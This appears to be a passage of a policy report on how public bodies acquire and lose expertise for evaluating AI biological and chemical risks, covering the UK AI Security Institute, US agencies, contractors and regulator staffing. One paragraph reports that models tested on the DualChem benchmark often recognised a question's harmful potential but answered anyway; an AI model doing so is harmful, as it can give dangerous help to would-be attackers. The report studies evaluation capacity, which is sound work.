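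Staff changes have caused less trouble so far. When Donoughe left for RAND in 2026, Götting took over, and Donoughe stayed on as an adviser. Losing several team members to an AI company at once would be more serious. Mueller praises his staff for turning down better-paid jobs in technology companies, which suggests that such offers exist.

The obvious remedy is to fund competitors, as Thurnherr and colleagues recommend for some biological evaluations. The usual objection is that the competitors would draw on the same few experts. Nemesys Insights, which wrote the bacterial prompts, is SecureBio's partner in the European contract, which is some evidence for this. Five groups seeking virologists with experience of the same viruses would contact many of the same people, and if those people shared a mistaken belief, it would appear in all five answer keys.

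The reply is less convincing about other kinds of error. Two groups that consulted the same virologists would still choose different things to test, write different scoring rules and make different programming mistakes. The supply of experts can also grow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for a larger network of experts in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence, and Donoughe went from cell biology to leading a major evaluation team within about a year. The reply is strongest in the short term, when splitting up the few experienced test designers could produce several weak teams instead of one good one.

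NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that evaluators in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States are developing methods separately, with limited technical exchange. It has set up a working group to bring them together, with technical advice from SecureBio. More exchange would make results easier to compare, but if everyone adopted SecureBio's methods, there would be fewer independent checks on those methods.

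A second group could start by recruiting virologists who had no part in the original test, asking them to answer and mark a sample of its questions, and publishing the disagreements. This would check both the answer key and the 36-person baseline. It would probably cost much closer to the $37,000 Good Ventures paid for its study than to the price of a new test.

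## How governments acquire expertise and lose it

Governments, like AI companies, can buy tests from suppliers such as SecureBio, but they still need some experts of their own, and there may be no supplier for classified subjects. A public body can hire specialists, borrow them from another agency, pay a contractor, develop a test jointly with a company, or learn by testing models itself. Most of these arrangements are temporary, so it matters what the public body keeps when they end.

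| Route | What the public body keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Finished tests, written methods, colleagues the specialist trained | The specialist's own judgement |
| Secondment | The same, plus a contact elsewhere in government | Day-to-day help |
| Contract | The finished test and any records the contract requires | The reasons behind the questions, unless someone wrote them down |
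| Joint development | The test, and the experience of staff who took part | The partner's engineers and network of experts |
| Testing models | Software, past results, knowledge of how models behave | Early access, if companies stop giving it |

### Hiring specialists in Britain

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the creation of what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100, which probably counts only the technical staff. The article puts the institute's government funding at £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at the £66 million a year the institute says it receives.

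Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay.

The pay ceiling is a much smaller problem for hiring biologists, whose usual salaries are well below it. The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team already includes virologists and bacteriologists, who work with engineers, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and long-standing policy specialists, according to *Engineering Lead- Chem Bio*, an advert for someone to run the team's software work for £125,000.

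For some posts, nationality and security rules restrict hiring more than pay does. The engineering job is open only to British nationals who can get security clearance, and they should normally have lived in the country for five years. The job may also require a higher level of clearance, for which applicants typically need about ten years' residence. A foreign virologist could write questions for a private supplier but couldn't take a post with these conditions. The rules don't apply to every job at the institute, since an American leads one of its teams.

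Slow hiring was another obstacle. Leading AI specialists are used to starting a new job about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring, which normally requires open competition, but the law lets it make exceptions. In 2024, the institute's parent department argued for one, saying the work was urgent and the government lacked the specialised AI skills it needed. The commission let the institute fill certain types of job without open competition, provided it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on whom it hired. It later offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

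The institute's growth, which took less than three years, is good evidence that public bodies can build expertise with money and time. But the department told the commission that it lacked AI specialists, not biologists. Britain's experience therefore shows that a government can quickly add AI engineers. It is weaker evidence that a body staffed by AI engineers could become competent in virology.

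Specialists appointed under exceptions to open competition also serve only for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom the institute appointed in April 2025 for 24 months. Because a new test can take more than a year to develop, someone in this job might take only one or two tests from first idea to regular use. A successor would inherit the questions and answer keys but might not know why the team had rejected others.

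The institute's leaders have changed too. Its former director became the department's interim head of AI in August 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The permanent job pays up to £174,000, only a fifth more than the maximum for the institute's ordinary staff. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was the institute's interim director in spring 2026. By the end of November, the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

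The government has kept access to some of this knowledge. The former director moved to the institute's parent department. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers can still ask both for advice. The government loses more when a researcher returns to an AI company, and that researcher may no longer be free to discuss new models with former colleagues.

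The institute keeps whatever its staff have written down or built, such as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's account of how to write questions and Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. Many people outside the institute could therefore help a new employee learn it.

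Software preserves knowledge of AI testing better than knowledge of biology. An engineer can read the code that runs a test and work out what it does, but a reader can't tell from an answer key why a virologist ruled out a plausible answer. An institute could preserve that reasoning by storing the reviewers' comments and the rejected questions with each test, and by making sure that at least two employees know each test well.

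### Borrowing specialists and sharing secrets

A secondment lends an official from one organisation to another for a fixed time. It works best when the government already employs the right people, as it often does for weapons and intelligence. When the secondment ends, the official takes some knowledge of AI back to the home agency and the institute keeps a contact with security clearance, so the government as a whole loses little. During the secondment, however, the home agency lacks a specialist, and it may call them back in a crisis, which is also when the institute needs them most.

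Secondment is also hard to arrange in very small fields. If an agency employs only three people who understand a particular weapons programme, lending one for two years is a serious loss, so it may prefer to keep all three and answer outsiders' questions instead.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's specialists drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with the company without revealing more sensitive information. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests.

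The classifier is a safeguard, but an evaluation could use the same method. Specialists with clearance decide what counts as dangerous, and engineers without clearance turn that decision into software. If the partnership ended, Anthropic would keep the classifier and the list of warning signs. But it might not know why each sign was included, and so might be unable to update the list safely if a new route to a weapon appeared. The agency would keep its nuclear specialists, who would have learned more about how people discuss nuclear subjects with a chatbot.

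### Paying for tests

The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, has bought much of its help with evaluations from contractors. In 2025, the European Commission, which includes the office, invited bids for about €9 million of AI safety work in six lots, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio, for example, has a three-year share of a Commission contract.

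Contracting gives the office access to people it would struggle to hire. Unlike the British institute, the office also has the legal power to demand access to a model for evaluation and to appoint outside experts to do the work. Contractors therefore don't need to rely on an AI company's goodwill.

The contracts determine what the office still has after three years. If it receives only finished tests and scores, new models will soon outgrow the tests and the office will have to hire someone to replace them. It would be better off if it also received the rejected questions, the reviewers' disagreements and every participant's answers in the human baseline. The best arrangement would also have its own staff sit in while the contractors choose what to test. This would slow the work and cost more, so an agency in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

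Stein and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement, in which a public body keeps a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies. Framework agreements, which settle the general terms in advance, would let the body appoint them quickly when demand rises. This could work well for virologists, who may be needed a great deal while a test is being written and hardly at all once it is in use. The experts would keep their laboratory jobs, so their practical knowledge would stay current. The public body would still need a permanent employee who knows which expert to call.

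### Developing a test with a company

Joint development requires more from the government than a contract does. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, worked with the US government's AI testing centre on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. They announced their research partnership in February 2025, and the benchmark came out about 20 months later, in October 2026.

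Scale asked the centre which area of national security to start with, and the centre chose chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together, while Scale contributed the skill and capacity to build evaluations. Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Each question has both harmless and potentially harmful uses.

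Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, says the team also wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model. Measuring that would take an uplift study, because the questions alone can't show it.

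The benchmark gives the government a test whose questions AI developers haven't seen. If the partnership ended, officials who had worked on it would still know how to choose a subject and judge the results, but most of the practical skill in building tests would remain at Scale. Encouragingly, Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build more of them in any field the government cared about.

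However, Scale provided continuity that the government couldn't. The benchmark still appeared even though the centre changed its name twice and lost two directors during the partnership. If the centre's own staff had been writing the questions, those departures could have delayed or ended the work. But relying on the company could leave nobody in government who fully understands the test, so officials would have to ask Scale what it measures.

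### What a small institute can lose

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Even if it spent all of this on staff, it could employ only 50 people at $200,000 each.

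It has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The replacement resigned after a few months. In November, the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also doing the job. Other staff had left too.

The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI models in mid-2026, and Congress began asking why in August. Without published reports, it is harder for outsiders to learn from the work or correct it. Staff departures could also become more damaging, because new employees and other countries' institutes may struggle to find an unpublished report once the people who wrote it have gone.

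In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the government planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News separately cites two former officials who say the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally.

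Critics worry political staff could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but neither would make up for losing the three officials' day-to-day work. In an organisation this small, three senior people may be the only ones who know how several tests work. They could still answer questions from elsewhere in government, which is better than losing them to a company, but they would have less time to train new staff.

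Staff cuts are easier to make than to reverse, and the White House has already had to rebuild biosecurity staff it had cut. Replacements need time to learn the tests, get security clearance and win the trust of AI companies. The government can shorten the time it takes to learn the tests by keeping good records, but probably not the time it takes to get clearance or win trust.

### Learning by testing

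An institute that regularly tests models learns which prompts bring out their abilities, how automated graders go wrong and which results are surprising. It can share much of this with new staff through software and old reports. Testing teaches its staff less about biology, so they still need virologists to check the models' answers.

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, medical devices and several kinds of cybersecurity learned from continued access to companies' information. Over time, this helped them write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. This suggests that a government should do some testing itself before handing the job to contractors, because officials who have never run a test will find it hard to write good rules for one.

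They also warn that the companies with the most access don't always share what they learn, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron accounting scandal. They therefore want governments to require access to information held by AI companies and by auditors.

The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. SecureBio had only one week with GPT-5.5, so a 17-day interruption could cover the whole testing period for a new model.

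The institute could still test the model after release and learn about the same abilities, but too late to influence the company's decision. It could also practise on models that anyone can download, which no foreign government can easily take away. These tend to be less capable than the best closed models, and their developers aren't there to explain how they work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute put less weight on testing before release and more on other work, such as helping private British evaluators to develop. A larger private sector would give the institute more people to hire from, though it would also have to compete with more employers for them.

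### How many people older regulators needed

To estimate how many staff a public body needs, Stein and colleagues looked at American regulators in other industries. For each one, they divided the number of auditing staff by an estimate of the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024:

staff for AI = (auditing staff ÷ industry revenue) × $25 billion

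For aviation, 1,822 staff and $63 billion in revenue give about 29 staff per billion dollars. Applying that ratio to AI gives 723 people, which the paper presents as a range of 600 to 900.

| Industry | Auditing staff | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | 600–900 |
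| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body overseeing advanced AI in a place as large as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks remain high and a few companies dominate the industry. They call their figures rough first estimates.

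The staff numbers are less precise than they look. For aviation, Stein and colleagues started with the 5,140 people in one programme at the Federal Aviation Administration. They assumed that these staff were split equally among the programme's three areas of responsibility, took one area's share, and subtracted a fifth of it to exclude enforcement. This gave 1,370 people, and a similar calculation for another office added 452. If the real split is uneven, the total could be wrong by hundreds.

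Scaling by revenue is a bigger problem. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily match the demand for audits. If AI companies doubled their prices and released the same models, their revenue might rise sharply but there would be no more models to test. A dangerous model that a small company released for free would also need testing, even though it brought in no revenue.

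The result also depends heavily on which revenue they use. For nuclear cybersecurity, they divide the number of staff by the $0.36 billion that they estimate nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity products, rather than by the plants' revenue from electricity. If that revenue were $36 billion, using it would scale the same 36 staff to 25 people instead of more than 1,000. The calculation also seems to contain a mistake, because 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion dollars, not 66.7. Correcting it would raise the estimate to 2,500 people, above the top of the published range.

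They also made an estimate that doesn't depend on revenue, by asking 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many staff each type of audit would take. For a critical model in the next one to three years, the answers were 10 to 100 people working for a month on each of four methods: expert red-teaming, tests with extensive tools, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Using all four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. A public body that did this for 12 models a year would need 40 to 400 full-time staff, plus managers and people to judge the results.

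This is a better basis for planning because it depends on the number of models and the work each one requires. But it is only the opinion of 11 people in 2024, and automated testing may have reduced some of the work since then. The British institute's staff of about 200 falls in the middle of the range, although many of them do research rather than routine testing.

We can't tell from these numbers how many people a public body needs to develop tests, because the regulators' figures exclude that stage. It may not need a large staff. SecureBio's virology test drew on 68 outside experts, but organising them took far fewer people. To develop tests, a government would probably gain more from a few experienced test designers with good contacts than from hundreds of inspectors.

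### Whether agencies have built the expertise they needed

Stein and colleagues claim that public bodies have historically built the competence they needed. They base this claim on *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), which mostly describes failure.

Lawrence and colleagues listed the 45 things that two executive orders and one act of Congress on AI required the US government to do, then searched public documents in late 2022 for evidence that it had done them. They could confirm fewer than 40 per cent. About 88 per cent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for AI had not done so. Roughly half or more had not published the required list of their uses of AI, including some known to use machine learning.

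They attribute this to vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership. Fewer than 2 per cent of new PhD graduates in machine learning went into government in 2020, compared with 60 per cent who went into industry. They also cite an earlier study of 22,000 regulations, which found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads held back the president's priorities. In 2026, the American testing centre had at least the problem of vacant leadership.

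The study gives little support to the claim that agencies have usually built the competence they needed, but it doesn't show that they are unable to build it. An agency with excellent scientists could still fail to publish a plan because nobody senior cared about it. The searches also covered only public documents, so they would have missed work that agencies did in private.

Stein and colleagues' own cases offer better support. American regulators employ large numbers of specialists in aircraft and medical devices, and technical staff make up more than 70 per cent of the Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams. But these regulators have had decades to build up their staff, and Stein and colleagues studied industries that already had established auditing systems. An agency that tried to build expertise and failed would have been less likely to be in their sample, so the cases show that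 success is possible but not how often it happens.

Agencies can improve within a few years when their instructions are clearer. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up from Stanford University, used data up to October 2024. Only 12 per cent of the agencies covered by one of the earlier orders had published an AI plan, but 86 per cent of a group of major agencies had published the compliance plans required by later rules. The two groups differ, which may exaggerate the improvement. Publishing a plan also takes much less expertise than writing a virology benchmark, and doesn't require an agency to hire scientists.

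## Whether public attention helps institutions build expertise

Thurnherr and colleagues' last premise is that institutions build expertise more readily when the public cares about the risk. If so, governments will find it easiest to build expertise on risks people already worry about, and will have to make a special effort for other risks.

Public salience, the attention and importance the public gives to a risk, can be very different from the size of the risk. Stein and colleagues rated how much harm each industry could do using the British government's register of national risks, which classes both a civil nuclear accident and a failure of the electricity grid as catastrophic. The register puts the chance of a grid failure at 1 to 5 per cent and a nuclear accident below 0.2 per cent. Yet their Google News searches returned 43 million results for the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and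 only about 50,000 for the cybersecurity of power grids.

Salience also differs from expert concern and from political priority. Scientists can worry for years about a danger that most people have never heard of, and ministers can prioritize an issue without pressure from voters. Lavertu (2013) points out in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* that an issue that matters to Congress may not matter to the public. Researchers often miss this distinction when they measure salience by counting newspaper stories or gauging politicians' interest. Lavertu prefers Gallup polls that ask Americans to name the most important problem facing the country.

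A poll like that would rarely detect concern about a risk as specific as a chatbot that helps people troubleshoot failed virus experiments. People worry about AI or pandemics in general, so an institute has to use that general concern to raise money for a specialized skill.

### How attention could turn into expertise

Suppose a newspaper reveals that a chatbot helped someone order dangerous DNA. Voters are alarmed, so the government lets its AI institute demand tests of new models. The institute uses this broader mandate to argue for a larger budget and hires ten biologists. After a year of testing models, the biologists know things that no newcomer does.

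Any of these steps can fail. The government could add duties without adding money, the institute could spend the money on lawyers, or the biologists could leave after six months. All the steps seem to have worked for Britain's AI Security Institute, announced a year after ChatGPT's release.

Stein and colleagues give a source only for the first step, that public concern may strengthen a public body's mandate and a lack of concern may undermine it. The source is *Political Standards*, a 2015 book by Karthik Ramanna, who studies how accounting rules are made. They say that private bodies can also build up resources in fields that get public attention, but this mechanism doesn't explain how, since a private body needs customers or donors rather than a mandate. SecureBio grew because AI companies and a large foundation wanted its tests, which is closer to expert concern than to public attention.

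*Thin Political Markets* (Ramanna, 2015), an article based on a book, describes areas of rule-making where the only experts have money at stake and the public isn't watching. Ramanna estimates that there are between five and 50 true experts in the world on any particular accounting question.

Ramanna's main example is the accounting for company takeovers. If someone pays $100,000 for a coffee shop with assets of $75,000 and debts of $30,000, the extra $55,000 is called goodwill. American companies used to spread this cost over several years, which lowered their reported profits. In 2000, investment banks, which earn fees from takeovers, proposed that managers should instead periodically estimate whether the goodwill had lost value, and record a cost only if it had. They made the case at a private meeting of the board that sets American accounting rules, with the support of large accounting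 firms. The board adopted very similar rules in 2001. Ramanna and a colleague later studied companies that very probably should have recorded a loss, and found that only 31 per cent had done so.

Ramanna thinks public attention would help because politicians and journalists would then watch over the process. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Karthik Ramanna on How a Quilt Of Special Interests Captured Corporate Accounting*, he says that public interest gives them an incentive "to become informed". But he does not say that regulators would then build expert staffs. He also says that insiders' knowledge is tacit and comes from daily practice, so even accounting professors can't replace working auditors. This suggests that regulators could not easily build such staffs.

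This description fits elicitation well, because AI companies know the most about it, but it fits virology much less well. Most virologists have no stake in whether an AI model passes a test, so a government can get impartial advice from them whether or not the public is paying attention.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues more broadly that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, 2012). *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book that contains this chapter, gives the example of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Once the conflicts of interest at accounting firms became a public scandal, the industry's usual methods of influence lost most of their effect. One of these methods is to have politicians refer a question to a committee of experts, many of them company appointees or employees.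 Public attention gives politicians more reason to seek independent advice. They may hire specialists to provide it, but they could also just listen to a different lobby.

Public attention may, however, lead to mandates that leave an agency less freedom to decide what to work on. Lavertu found that, among 247 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992, those on issues that usually get little public attention had, by one measure, 48 per cent more provisions that left decisions to government agencies. He tentatively suggests that when interest groups expect the public to keep watching, they want the details fixed in law because they can't predict what officials will do under pressure.

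A law that leaves an agency few decisions could still require many experts. It could order the agency to test every new model for biological risks, for example, which would take many biologists. Lavertu counted the decisions that laws left to agencies, not the people agencies hired. The pattern also came mostly from lasting differences between issues, so it is weak evidence about what happens after a sudden scandal.

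### What is left when attention fades

Public attention rarely lasts. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which experts notice a problem, a crisis alarms the public, people realise what a solution would cost, and interest declines. The issue then enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (Downs, quoted in Cahn's summary of the model). If an institute's expertise depended on constant public attention, the institute would lose that expertise at this point.

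The hardest work may also begin only after public attention fades. Lavertu cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened American bank regulation after the financial crisis. According to one finance lobbyist, the act settled no more than 25 per cent of the details. Regulators had to work out the rest, and a consumer lobbyist expected to have less public anger to draw on at that stage.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In each policy area, this activity peaked when public concern did or soon afterwards. It then declined, but not to its earlier level. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per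 cent higher afterwards. They explain that a surge of interest creates programmes and agencies that don't disappear automatically when interest declines.

This offers hope that a scare can be turned into lasting expertise, but the evidence is indirect. Peters and Hogwood counted organisations, not the specialists in them, and they accept that a reorganisation can leave the work unchanged. For defence and international affairs, two of the five areas, their records cover only about seven years before the peak. Much of the later activity also consisted of replacing organisations. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. The American AI testing centre has been through something similar and now has its third name.

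Training a virologist takes longer than most scares last, so during a surge of attention an institute can hire mostly people who were already trained when the surge began. Whether they stay depends on whether the institute spent the extra money on permanent posts or short projects.

### Testing the claim on older regulators

Stein and colleagues' appendix has enough data for a rough test, although they don't carry one out. They measure salience by the number of Google News results from 2019 to 2024 for an industry's name and the word "risk". More than 15 million results count as high salience and fewer than 5 million as low. They also give the size of each public body's auditing staff and the share who are technical specialists. All three figures are available for eight industries.

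| Industry | News results (millions) | Salience | Auditing staff | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms | 49 | High | 50 | 20% |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 43 | High | 36 | At least 50% |
| Medical devices | 20.7 | High | 1,207 | Nearly 100% |
| Accounting | 14.5 | Medium | 2 | 86% |
| Credit ratings | 14.1 | Medium | 30 | 5% |
| Aviation | 11.8 | Medium | 1,822 | 86% |
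| Cybersecurity of power grids | 0.05 | Low | 11 | 80% |
| Radio devices | 0.04 | Low | 8 | 28% |

If attention builds expertise, the public bodies in charge of industries that get more public attention should have more staff, and perhaps a larger share of specialists. The estimated number of specialists in the next table is each body's total staff multiplied by the share who are technical, with "at least 50%" counted as 50 per cent and "nearly 100%" as 100 per cent.

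| Salience | Average technical share | Median staff | Median number of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (3 industries) | 57% | 50 | 18 |
| Medium (3) | 59% | 30 | 2 |
| Low (2) | 54% | 10 | 6 |

The technical share is almost the same at every level of salience. The median number of staff rises with salience, from about 10 to 50, but the number of specialists, which bears more directly on the claim, doesn't rise steadily.

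Ranking the industries gives a similar result. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is 0.38 for salience and staff, and almost exactly 0 for salience and technical share. With eight industries, a correlation would have to be about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a moderate effect in either direction.

Even the rise in staff depends on one counting decision. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and employs more than 800 people. The appendix counts only the two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who deal with the board's appointments and budget, perhaps because the board is legally a private non-profit. If the board's staff counted, the median for medium salience would rise from 30 to more than 800, well above the median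 for high salience. The board is also better evidence for the claim than anything in the table, since a scandal led directly to the creation of a large body of specialists.

Larger industries may simply need more inspectors. Median staffing per billion dollars of industry revenue is about 6.5 people for high salience, 0.2 for medium and 7 for low, so it does not rise steadily with salience. Staff numbers also depend on how directly a public body is involved. American officials certify aircraft and approve medical devices themselves, which takes many people, while private firms do most of the checking of radio devices.

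The measure of salience, the number of search results, also has problems. The search for the cybersecurity of nuclear plants returned 43 million results and the search for "plane" returned 11.8 million, but nuclear cybersecurity is unlikely to get nearly four times as much public attention as aircraft safety. Moving aviation alone from medium to high salience would raise the median number of staff for high salience from 50 to about 630. For AI, Stein and colleagues searched for "AI foundation model", a phrase that few people outside the field use, and got 6.5 million results. They therefore list AI's salience as medium in the appendix, but in the main text they call it high and say this allows public oversight to grow.

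They defend the method by citing a 2013 study by Mellon on internet search data. But Mellon examined Google Trends, which tracks what people search for, whereas a count of news results tracks what publishers put online. Lavertu considers newspaper counts a much worse guide to the public's priorities than polls.

The timing is also a problem. The news results cover 2019 to 2024, but American aviation and medical regulators built up their staff over decades, and recent attention can't have caused earlier hiring. To test whether attention builds expertise, researchers would need to follow the same agencies through periods of high and low attention. Stein and colleagues don't claim to have shown that attention has a causal effect, and the numbers wouldn't support that claim.

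### Three American cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the best example of public attention leading to expertise. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, so the FDA needed scientists to check the evidence.

One of these scientists, Frances Kelsey, received an application in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey, who had degrees in both pharmacology and medicine, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. An American newspaper published Kelsey's story in July 1962. Within three months, Congress unanimously passed a law that also required companies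 to prove their drugs worked.

Kelsey's expertise came before the public attention of 1962 and helped to cause it. The earlier scandal had created her job. Public attention changed the law within months, but building the expertise took years. In 1966 the FDA still couldn't do all the work itself, so it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside experts reviewed more than 3,000 older drugs.

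The FDA's expertise lasted because the law created permanent work. Companies had to apply to the agency before selling a new drug, so it needed reviewers even when drugs were not in the news. AI institutes that depend on companies' voluntary cooperation have no guarantee of steady work.

The White House, by contrast, cut back its biosecurity expertise. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, a team of about 30 people coordinated the agencies that deal with biological dangers and advised senior officials on science. The Trump administration cut the team in 2025, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises an August 2026 report by The Washington Post. The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy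 and a health security unit in the National Security Council. It did this only five years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which drew about as much public attention as a biological risk can.

The rebuilding in 2026 is only partly a response to AI. The pandemic office reopened in the spring after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fears about AI seem to have contributed more to a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official, and to several briefings that OpenAI gave the White House and about half a dozen agencies. A White House official told The Washington Post that the administration had been working on policy for over a year, but did not answer questions about staffing.

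An initiative and some briefings are evidence of political priority, but not yet of expertise. The experts who spoke to the newspaper thought that reopening one office was not enough. A government is also in an awkward position when it learns about a risk from a company whose products might create it. Ramanna describes a similar situation in accounting.

Public attention first built expertise in misinformation research and then helped destroy it. After Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, American universities and government agencies set up teams to study false stories online. Stanford University opened its Internet Observatory in 2019. Republican politicians came to see this work as a way to censor conservatives. Researchers replied that they had no power to remove anyone's posts. Activists sued the researchers, and a congressional committee demanded their emails.

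The Department of Homeland Security announced a board on disinformation in 2022 and closed it within months. The Stanford group lost most of its leading staff in 2024. In 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants for misinformation research, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Individual researchers keep their knowledge when a team breaks up, but the team loses its data, routines and ability to train newcomers.

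A count of news results would have shown high salience throughout, because it counts hostile and friendly articles alike. But attention can lead politicians to pay for experts only if enough of the public thinks the experts are part of the solution.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how populist politicians have made expertise a target, as when the British minister Michael Gove said during the Brexit campaign that people "have had enough of experts". Culpepper focuses mainly on how this weakens business, which has long used its expertise to win arguments. But a virologist at a government institute also depends on politicians who respect expertise, and can lose influence in the same way.

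### Whether political parties have to agree

The three cases suggest that attention builds expertise when the main parties agree about the risk. Nobody in Congress defended thalidomide. Republicans and Democrats both wanted to prevent biological attacks but disagreed about which offices were useful, and the staff came and went. They also disagreed about whether misinformation or the people studying it posed the greater danger.

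Agreement isn't strictly necessary, however. Americans have argued about climate change along party lines for decades, but for most of that time agencies such as NASA still employed many climate scientists. Their work used satellites and long-term records that were valuable for other purposes, and they had allies in universities. Agreement makes it easier to create a team, but an existing team can often survive disagreement if it has several sources of funding or if other people depend on its work.

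The FDA's experience also involved disagreement, since drug companies had opposed reform before the thalidomide story. Culpepper's argument explains why they lost. Siding with an industry becomes politically risky when voters are watching closely. Public attention may therefore produce some of the agreement that seems necessary for it to work, at least when the harm is as easy to see as a birth defect.

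Public attention is less likely to help institutions build expertise now if people get their news from different places. Culpepper thinks attention can balance the power of business only when people have access to the same news. Suppose half the country reads that a chatbot nearly helped to start an epidemic, and the other half reads that the company invented the danger to keep out competitors. Both halves would be paying attention, but there wouldn't be much support for hiring virologists.

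Biological evaluations are less likely than misinformation evaluations to become partisan issues, because experts can more easily settle the right answers. But Covid-19 turned vaccines and laboratory safety into party issues in the United States, and virologists received some of the anger. An institute that presents its biological work as part of a campaign against AI companies, or against a political party's health policy, would take an avoidable risk.

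### Whether attention takes experts away from other risks

The public can follow only a few issues at once, which is the starting point for both Culpepper and Downs. This is a problem for evaluations because there are so few experienced test designers. Suppose ten people in a country can design a good biological evaluation, and four of them work on crop diseases. If a scare about engineered flu leads the government to double salaries for work on human viruses, some of the four will probably move. The country then has more expertise on flu and less on crops, but no more overall.

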